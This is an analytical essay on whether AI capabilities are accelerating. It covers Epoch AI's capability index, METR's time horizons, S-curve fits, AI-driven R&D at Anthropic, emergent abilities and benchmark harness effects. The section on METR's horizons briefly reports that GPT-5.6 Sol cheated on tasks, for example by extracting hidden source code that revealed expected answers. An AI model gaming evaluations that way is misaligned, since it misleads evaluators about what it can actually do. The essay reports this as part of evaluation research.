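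Altman's case for ever-larger investment in AI depends on value growing super-exponentially with intelligence. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources and value grows only exponentially with intelligence, then value is a power of resources, V = R^c. If *c* is below 1, doubling resources less than doubles value, and ever-larger investments would eventually lose money. Super-exponential growth in value would rule this out in the long run, but Altman gives no data for it, and his company depends on investors who believe it.

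Whether value is convex depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who work with coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, so her benefit is capped at 100 percent accuracy. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, which has no upper limit. Even if both use the same model, further falls in its error rate soon stop mattering to the first engineer but keep lengthening the tasks the second can hand over.

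In chess, the value of greater strength can level off quickly. The Elo rating, the standard measure of strength, is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so each equal rise in rating multiplies the odds by the same amount. A program rated 400 points above a human champion should have odds of 10 to 1, and one rated 800 points above should have odds of 100 to 1. But the program's expected share of the points rises only from 91 to 99 percent. A cheap phone can already beat the world champion, and a much stronger program would be no more useful for that purpose.

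Value appears to accelerate most sharply with ability in winner-take-all contests, where prizes depend on rank. Lewis points out that the footballer Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times as fast as an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times as hard, though the greatest players can earn at least ten times as much as the rest or win at least ten times as many championships. A government contract may also go to whichever model does best on some test, however small its lead. If every company's models improve by the same amount, the same company still wins the contract, and the total value doesn't go up.

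For safety, the relevant contest may be between attackers and defenders, where a small lead can also matter a lot. Other dangers depend on a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps towards a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm, so harm would rise steeply around that threshold and then flatten out. They also give an example in which harm grows even though the test result improves. If a model misbehaves half as often each year but each incident does three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by 50 percent a year.

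Productivity measurements so far give little support to the idea that value is convex. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while in METR's studies AI went from lowering programmers' output by 20 percent to raising it by 20 percent, with many caveats. Taken at face value, a fivefold increase in horizon went with a 1.5-fold increase in output per programmer, relative to working without AI. Lewis also thinks that coding agents have already changed how programmers work, but that this change doesn't show up in the horizon curve, which stayed on trend.

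The poor match could be temporary, since programmers may need time to change their habits and companies may need to build better tools around the models. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, which fits Altman's claim better. But Altman also says that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to much more use, so revenue could grow quickly even if each extra unit of ability were worth no more than the last. The forum post *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking usage, economic impact and what people are willing to pay, though it notes that these figures are harder to get and arrive later than test scores.

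### How far the argument gets

The logarithmic link between inputs and score is well supported as long as the inputs keep multiplying, but it explains only why the score rises in a straight line. Any acceleration in capability has to come from the length of tasks that AI can complete. The case for this is good, because under every model of failure described above, cutting the failure rate by a given proportion multiplies the length of those tasks, though nobody knows whether halving it makes them 1.5 or 3 times longer. There is also direct evidence in METR's data, where steady gains in raw score have accompanied exponential gains in time horizon. It is plausible that each further gain is worth more than the last in some contests, but doubtful that this holds as a general rule.

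So we should expect a steady rise in score to mean an accelerating rise in how long an AI system can work without help. But the same evidence is no reason to think the system's intelligence is accelerating, because Lewis's interpretation of the exponential fits the data equally well.

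## What the measured trends show

The longest careful records of AI progress are Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) and METR's time horizons. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. Researchers disagree about whether the models or the tests caused the speedup, whether progress will level off soon, and whether AI systems have begun to speed up their own development.

### How Epoch AI calculates the index

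Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C*, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Rasch formula with an added slope, which sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The table compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

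| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results. Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on the same benchmark, which puts it 2 units above A. B also scores 50 percent on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals B's capability. Model C is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 88 percent, which puts it 2 units above B and 4 above A, even though A and C have no test in common.

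Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force the scores to rise in a straight line. Scores shift as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in one edition of the index and was slightly behind in a later one.

### Six points a year, then fourteen

The best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI, rising from 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It rose from 137 with OpenAI's o1-mini to 162 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by June 2026.

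The index also jumped between the two lines, then rose along the second, steeper one. o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than three months earlier. At the old pace, that gain would have taken 13 months. Even if o1-mini's true score was at the bottom of its margin of error, the gain was about twice what would be expected from the old trend.

Whether that steeper trend has changed again depends on where the record is split. The frontier gained about 15 points a year up to GPT-5, in August 2025, and about 15 a year from then until Claude Fable 5. Splitting the record instead at GPT-5 Pro, which came two months after GPT-5 and scored 0.3 points higher, gives 13 points a year before the split and 18 after.

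### Which curve fits best

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes for the trend. In the formulas, *t* is time and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Shape | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and the rest | A jump and a new pace |
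| A line with at most one bend | | A new pace, without a jump |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises, slowly or quickly depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The yearly gain grows by the same factor each year |
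| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a definite date |

Epoch AI fitted these shapes to the ECI, METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. It used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

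A curve with more constants can usually fit its own data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the shapes by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each shape to the results up to a certain date, measured its error over the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. It then checked whether the best-predicting shape changed when it left out individual models or short periods. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a line between successive record-holders so that a company doesn't seem to progress faster just because it releases models more often.

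Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models starts with a jump and is two to three times as steep. Several upward curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. This matters for forecasts because the two-line fit predicts the same gain every year, while the curves predict gains that grow every year. The two-line fit also requires sorting the models into two groups, which nobody would have thought of doing before reasoning models existed, and it can't predict the next jump.

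A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Models on this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained them for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct results. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

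### METR's time horizons

METR (2026) published its current series, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, o3's at two hours, GPT-5's at three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5's at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected an error, which lowered the Opus 4.5 figure to 4 hours 53 minutes. The doubling time depends on the starting year and the set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, old set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, new set of 228 tasks | Growth per year at the newer rate |
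|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row is the same for both sets partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the new tasks, although the models are mostly the same. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR considers the new set better but accepts that its mix of difficulty is slightly different.

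The rise was also uneven, which a single doubling time doesn't show. The horizon went from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o, in May 2024, to 121 minutes with o3 eleven months later, doubling every two and a half months. From o3 to Opus 4.5, it doubled only about every five months. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly harder than its 2-minute ones. This may explain part of the faster growth, since the models were crossing that range at the time.

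In 2026 METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

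In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, near the upper limit of what it can measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

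Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

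Some critics think the chart misleads even about programming and research, because companies rarely have tasks as tidy as METR's. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than predicted by extrapolating METR's chart. Four months is a short time, and people may give a model different kinds of tasks as they get used to it. But Naam is right that a company's own work is better evidence about automation than tasks chosen because a computer can mark them.

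### The case for an S-curve

Any score with a maximum of 100 percent has to level off. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* notes that an exponential curve fitted to GDPval, a test based on professional work, would have passed 100 percent in April 2026. The post is right that such a curve makes no sense, but the limit comes from the test, and a better model can still score higher on a harder one. Time horizons have no maximum, so an S-curve in METR's data would be more informative.

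METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and small changes in the data can then move the estimated ceiling enormously. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reply that the slowdown may already have begun. They took the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025 and fitted

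h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where *h* is the horizon in minutes, *d* is the release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The turning point, at which the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, came out as 6 June 2025.

Their average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that the comparison isn't fair, because they minimised the error in minutes while METR minimised it in the logarithm of the horizon. A 20 percent miss is about 35 minutes on a 173-minute horizon but less than 2 minutes on an 8-minute one. A curve fitted in minutes therefore follows the last few models closely, and the others may have little effect on it.

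An S-curve is at half its final height when its growth starts to slow. The best horizon that METR had measured by June 2025 was 94 minutes, so a curve that turned then would level off at a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same older tasks. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview then reached about 12 and 16 hours. The new tasks do give higher readings for recent models, but the difference is far too small to explain horizons this far above the predicted ceiling.

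Ge and colleagues also have a more plausible model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the base model can do:

h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

*B* stands for the base model and *R* for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. *R* is zero for models without reasoning training. On this account, base models improved exponentially until making them bigger became too expensive, and then reasoning, which was new and improving quickly, kept the overall curve rising. The estimated turning points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On the same account, horizons level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

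The paper proves that a simplified version of its model, the product of several S-curves that turn one after another, grows roughly exponentially until the last one turns. Each curve represents a technology, which adds about 1 to the growth rate before its turning point and almost nothing afterwards, so with three technologies the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to zero. METR's doubling time has shortened, which the simplified version can't explain without a supply of new technologies. The version fitted to the data can speed up for a while because its reasoning term starts at zero.

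The fitted version is hard to test on the first half of 2026, because its forecast is almost the same as that of METR's original exponential until July. Both forecasts were too low. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, the last horizon in the data, 173 minutes, would grow to only a little over five hours by May 2026. The fitted version predicts a plateau after that, but METR's November finding that some capabilities are still growing exponentially counts against this prediction.

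*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning, which gives a way to check progress in the base model. GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at that success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If base models had levelled off in late 2024, there should be a clear slowdown by the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, though a seven-year trend might hide a recent slowdown.

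Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and didn't claim to have a reliable forecast of their own. They are right that the growth must stop at some point and that fitting a curve to past data can't establish when. But the dates they estimated have been poor predictions so far.

### Whether the models or the tests changed in 2024

When Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace, it found that growth in the ECI had sped up by 90 percent in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon by 40 percent in October 2024. Critics suspect that both measures contain the same distortion, because researchers began using tests that separate models more sharply at about the time reasoning models arrived. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it would otherwise be.

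Epoch AI's formula allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. But it assumes that all benchmarks follow an S-curve of the same basic form, and the estimation pulls unusual slopes towards the typical one. Suppose a new benchmark has a true slope of 0.21 but an estimated slope of 0.14. A climb from 20 to 80 percent on it is worth 13 ECI points, but the index would show 20. Progress would seem to speed up once such benchmarks became common.

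Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and about twice as steep without the pull towards the typical slope. Many of the newer benchmarks also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which companies train reasoning models to do. This could weight the whole index towards those models' strengths.

Epoch AI's cross-checks don't rule this out. WeirdML, the measure that shows no acceleration, is a single test with a shallow slope. Only one benchmark in the mathematics index, MATH Level 5, is from before 2024, and its slope is 30 to 40 percent lower than the others'.

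METR's tasks may have a similar break between short and long tasks. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another collection. The models' raw scores start to rise faster at around 25 percent, which is roughly the score a model would get by completing only the short tasks. The long tasks may separate models more sharply because small differences in reliability compound over many steps.

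Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25 percent, an odd result that fits this explanation. METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve is steeper, so it drops below 50 percent success at a shorter task length.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary model V3, and released the two less than a month apart. R1 has an ECI of 139.7, and V3 has an ECI of 133.1. The 6.6-point difference is the same size as o1-mini's jump, and more than a year's progress at the old pace. Tests that favour reasoning may exaggerate the difference, but they probably don't explain all of it.

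The jump in 2024 was probably real. The steeper slope afterwards may be real too, but it is less certain because it depends on comparing models from different years, which mostly took different tests. Nobody can say with much confidence whether progress became 1.4 or 2.3 times as fast.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI systems begin to do much of the research that improves them, the curves should bend upwards again. In tests on simulated data, Epoch AI's method reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. But the simulated speed-up happened all at once, whereas a real one might build gradually. Outsiders also couldn't detect it until the companies released the faster-improving models.

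In September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic while the company was developing Claude Opus 5.5. A much deeper investigation followed on 5 November, after Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

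METR judged overall that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain. Researchers at Anthropic still used the models mainly as assistants.

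The result depends on unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), the earlier estimates were at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 documentation and about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 documentation. The figure rose to 1.9 when METR added more unreleased models. He writes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace.

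Epoch AI's public scores support much the same view. The scores of Anthropic's best models rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then 16 points a year to Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), or 1.3 times as fast. Claude Fable 5 came out only twelve days after Opus 4.8, and including it raises the later pace to 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the pace before Sonnet 4.5.

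METR itself listed several weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers must rely on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster.

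Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight, since people had answered quickly and one person's output isn't the same as the company's. The models were improving only about twice as fast, so if the staff were anywhere near right, something else must have been holding the research back.

AI progress looks more modest in an experiment on a real research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same training speedup. People need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no speedup beyond random noise,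 while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. At best, AI was cheaper than people for budgets up to $3,300.

The speedrun already had 78 records when the models started, so the easy improvements were gone. Still, the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 is what one would expect if AI had only recently begun to contribute its own ideas.

Even after a confirmed doubling, progress could be linear, exponential or faster than exponential. Suppose a gain of a certain size used to take 12 months, and AI has cut the time for the next one to 6. If AI's contribution stays at that level, every later gain also takes 6 months, and progress follows a steeper straight line. If each gain adds the same amount to the speed of research, successive gains take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and growth is exponential. If each gain doubles the speed, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and in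 theory an infinite number of gains would fit into two years.

Which of these happens depends on what else limits research, such as the compute available for experiments. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

The table sets out the shape of each record and the main reason to doubt it.

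| Measure | Apparent shape | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | A jump in 2024, then a straight line at 14 points a year instead of 6 | Newer benchmarks may exaggerate the change of slope |
| Mathematics index | A jump and a steeper line | Only one of its benchmarks predates 2024 |
| WeirdML index | One straight line | About a year of data from before the reasoning models |
| METR's 50 percent horizon | Exponential, doubling every 3 to 7 months depending on the period | Very few long tasks with measured human times, and unreliable above 16 hours |
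| Horizon without written reasoning | Exponential, doubling about once a year | Covers questions of only a few minutes |
| Real tasks at OpenAI | Slower growth than METR's chart implies | Four months of one company's data |
| Anthropic's internal index | About twice as fast since October 2025 | Unreleased models and redacted evidence |

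## Why progress can look sudden

A score can jump because the models improved a lot in a short time. It can also jump because of the scoring method, the timing of model releases, or the software around the model during the test. These causes look the same on a chart, but each requires a different check.

### All-or-nothing marking

In the early 2020s, language models seemed to acquire some skills all at once as companies made them bigger. For example, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent.

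*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists 137 examples. One is recognizing whether a word has the same meaning in two different contexts. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of this, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without the design changes they had suggested, apparently because it was much bigger. If skills arrive like this, a dangerous one could be missing from one model and present in the next.

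*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers an explanation that needs no sudden change in the models. A model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, which rises smoothly with the model's size. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the probabilities multiply, as they do in tasks with many steps, so accuracy on five-digit answers is about *p*⁵.

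Suppose a model answers questions with five-digit answers and has an independent probability *p* of getting each digit right. Raising *p* from 40 to 60, 80 and 95 percent raises the share of fully correct answers from 1 to 8, 33 and 77 percent. The average number of correct digits rises much more evenly, from 2 to 3, 4 and 4.75.

This formula explains much of the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy. For four-digit answers, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting each digit right about 32, 53 and 95 percent of the time. The last gain is still the largest, but it came with a 13-fold increase in model size, while the gain before it came with only a doubling. Per-digit accuracy therefore rose more slowly for each tenfold increase in size in the stretch where the jump appears.

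Schaeffer and his co-authors re-marked GPT-3's answers by counting how many changes each needed to be correct, and the curves became smooth. They also found that small models that had seemed to score zero got a few sums right when given many more to try. Over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, came from two all-or-nothing marking rules. The team could also make simple image-processing networks look emergent by choosing a harsh enough rule.

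Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match marking could hide gradual improvement, but thought this explained only part of the pattern. Berti and colleagues are more critical of the mirage argument. They argue that counting wrong digits is a strange way to measure arithmetic, because if the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Some tasks, including French-to-English translation, also showed a jump under marking that gives partial credit.

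### What later experiments found

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that luck plays a large part in whether a model learns a task. They trained hundreds of small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned a general method and a group that had failed.

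As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size, as companies usually do, sees a jump if one model fails and the next size up succeeds. The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match marking with a continuous measure of error, so the marking rule hadn't created the groups.

They found a similar split on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, after partly resetting a small language model 80 times and retraining it. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the new training data, nearly every copy scored close to zero. At 10 percent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 percent all of them did about as well as guessing or better. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in multiple-choice format.

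Later studies mostly agree that single skills can appear abruptly while the overall score rises smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that some skills appear suddenly and at random points in training, when a model learns which earlier words to attend to. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because some jumps also appear in continuous measures and inside the models.

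One example is the induction head, a component that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In one study, induction heads formed within a short stretch of training and the models became much better at using earlier text, but the overall training loss showed only a small bump. A model learns many such skills at different times, so their jumps average out in the overall loss.

This may also explain why Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues describe, tested more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jump with model size on any of them. Each benchmark combines many skills, which can hide a sudden gain in one of them. An IQ-style score that averages several benchmarks would hide such gains even more.

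Researchers can check whether a jump comes from the scoring by rescoring the same answers with partial credit and adding enough questions to detect rare successes. If the jump remains, they can train several copies of the model with different random seeds to see whether it was partly luck.

A sudden change in behaviour can also come from gradual change inside the model. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then after a long delay starts getting the new ones right. Barez and colleagues describe research that found the general method had been forming gradually during the delay. In principle, developers could watch for such changes as an early warning, but nearly all the demonstrations so far have used finished models whose behaviour the researchers already knew.

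### A new method

The clearest burst on the IQ charts came in September 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the Mensa puzzles, o1 scored about 120, compared with 101 for Claude-3 six months earlier.

o1 scored about 19 points higher than the previous best model. DaniWeb's *ChatGPT is Now Smarter Than 90% of the Population* makes the jump look almost twice as large by comparing o1 with GPT-4, which scored 85 but was no longer the best model by then. Even the 19-point gain is uncertain, since The Deep Dive put the IQ of current AI at anywhere from 100 to 120 after the offline test as well.

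After o1, Lott predicted that AI models would start to pass 140 in 2026. They passed 140 on the public test slightly early, in November 2025, but the best offline score was still 136 in July 2026.

All-or-nothing marking may have exaggerated o1's jump, because a Mensa puzzle can take several steps of reasoning. But o1 kept its lead on Lott's unpublished questions, and o1-mini's gain on Epoch AI's index, which draws on many benchmarks, equaled 13 months of progress. The best check of a new method is to compare two models that differ only in that method. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 come close, since they share a base model, and R1's reasoning training added 6.6 points on the same index.

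The next reasoning model, o3, made an even larger jump. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, called it a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT models had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 percent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet's comparison leaves out o1, which came out in between. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, so some of the gain may be specific to this kind of puzzle.

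### Release dates

Suppose a company's models improve by 2 points a month, and it finishes models that score 100 in January, 106 in April and 112 in July. If it never releases the April model, the chart shows one rise of 12 points instead of two rises of 6. The pace is still 2 points a month, so this isn't a burst. But if a rival releases a model that scores 106 in June, the frontier seems to gain 6 points between June and July, three times the usual pace.

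If every company waited six months between finishing a model and releasing it, the whole line on the chart would move six months to the right but keep its shape. Delays change the shape only when they get longer or shorter.

Irregular releases and delays have both affected real charts. Anthropic's recent pace on Epoch AI's index looks faster partly because the company released Claude Fable 5 only twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8. It can hardly have made that much progress in twelve days, so it must have been working on both models at once. OpenAI published test results for o3 in December 2024 but didn't release a version to the public until April 2025, so a chart that uses release dates shows the gain four months late.

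Dating each model by when its training ended would remove this effect. Companies rarely publish those dates, but METR came close to this approach when it included Anthropic's unreleased models in its investigation. When a company holds a model back, the public chart can also be falsely reassuring, because it omits abilities the company already has.

### Testing conditions

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent, according to ARC Prize's paper on it. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the same test setup and, on the same day, 99.9 percent in a different one.

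The two setups use different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse its earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

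| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is progress, because both scores used the same harness. It was also unusually fast. If ARC-AGI-3 separates models as sharply as Epoch AI estimates the first ARC-AGI does, the rise equals about 28 points on Epoch AI's index. A gain of that size would take two years at the recent pace of 14 points a year, but this one took less than six months. Companies may have become especially good at this kind of game, since some of the games are public and they could practise on them.

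The score may also be very sensitive to small improvements. Once the best models understood how a game worked, they usually played it about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected that they might need many more moves. A modest improvement in working out rules could therefore turn many near-zero scores into nearly perfect ones.

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent shows how much lower Astra scores when it can't keep its own reasoning. It isn't progress over time, because both scores come from the same model on the same day. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

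TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports mixed up the two setups. Many compared Astra's 99.9 percent in a Provider Adapter with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. TNW admits making the same mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, both in the Standard harness. Measuring how much models had improved with their memory intact would require running the older ones in a Provider Adapter too.

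### Christiano and Yudkowsky

These cases bear on an older argument about whether AI will improve smoothly all the way to dangerous levels. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that it probably will. Before anyone builds a very valuable machine, someone will usually have built a slightly worse one, because the worse version would already be worth money. Many groups compete to improve what already works, so they make each improvement as soon as it becomes possible. One group could make a huge leap only if the others had overlooked something big.

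Yudkowsky, who debated this with Christiano in 2021, replied that in hindsight people can nearly always find some measure that rose smoothly, but the abilities they care about can still arrive abruptly. A language model's loss falls predictably as the model gets bigger, but nobody could tell from that curve when models would learn to add. He also pointed out that in human evolution, brains changed gradually over millions of years, and then technology advanced rapidly within a few thousand. Christiano's answer is that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas companies work directly on whatever makes money.

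Reasoning models give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. A jump worth 13 months of progress on a broad index is some evidence against Christiano's view, since thousands of researchers had already been looking for ways to improve AI models. But DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, so no company kept the method to itself for long, as Christiano would expect. Yudkowsky's claim is harder to test, because a curve that looks smooth afterwards doesn't count against it. To test it, the two sides would have to name the ability and the measure in advance and predict the date.

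### Jumps in other technologies
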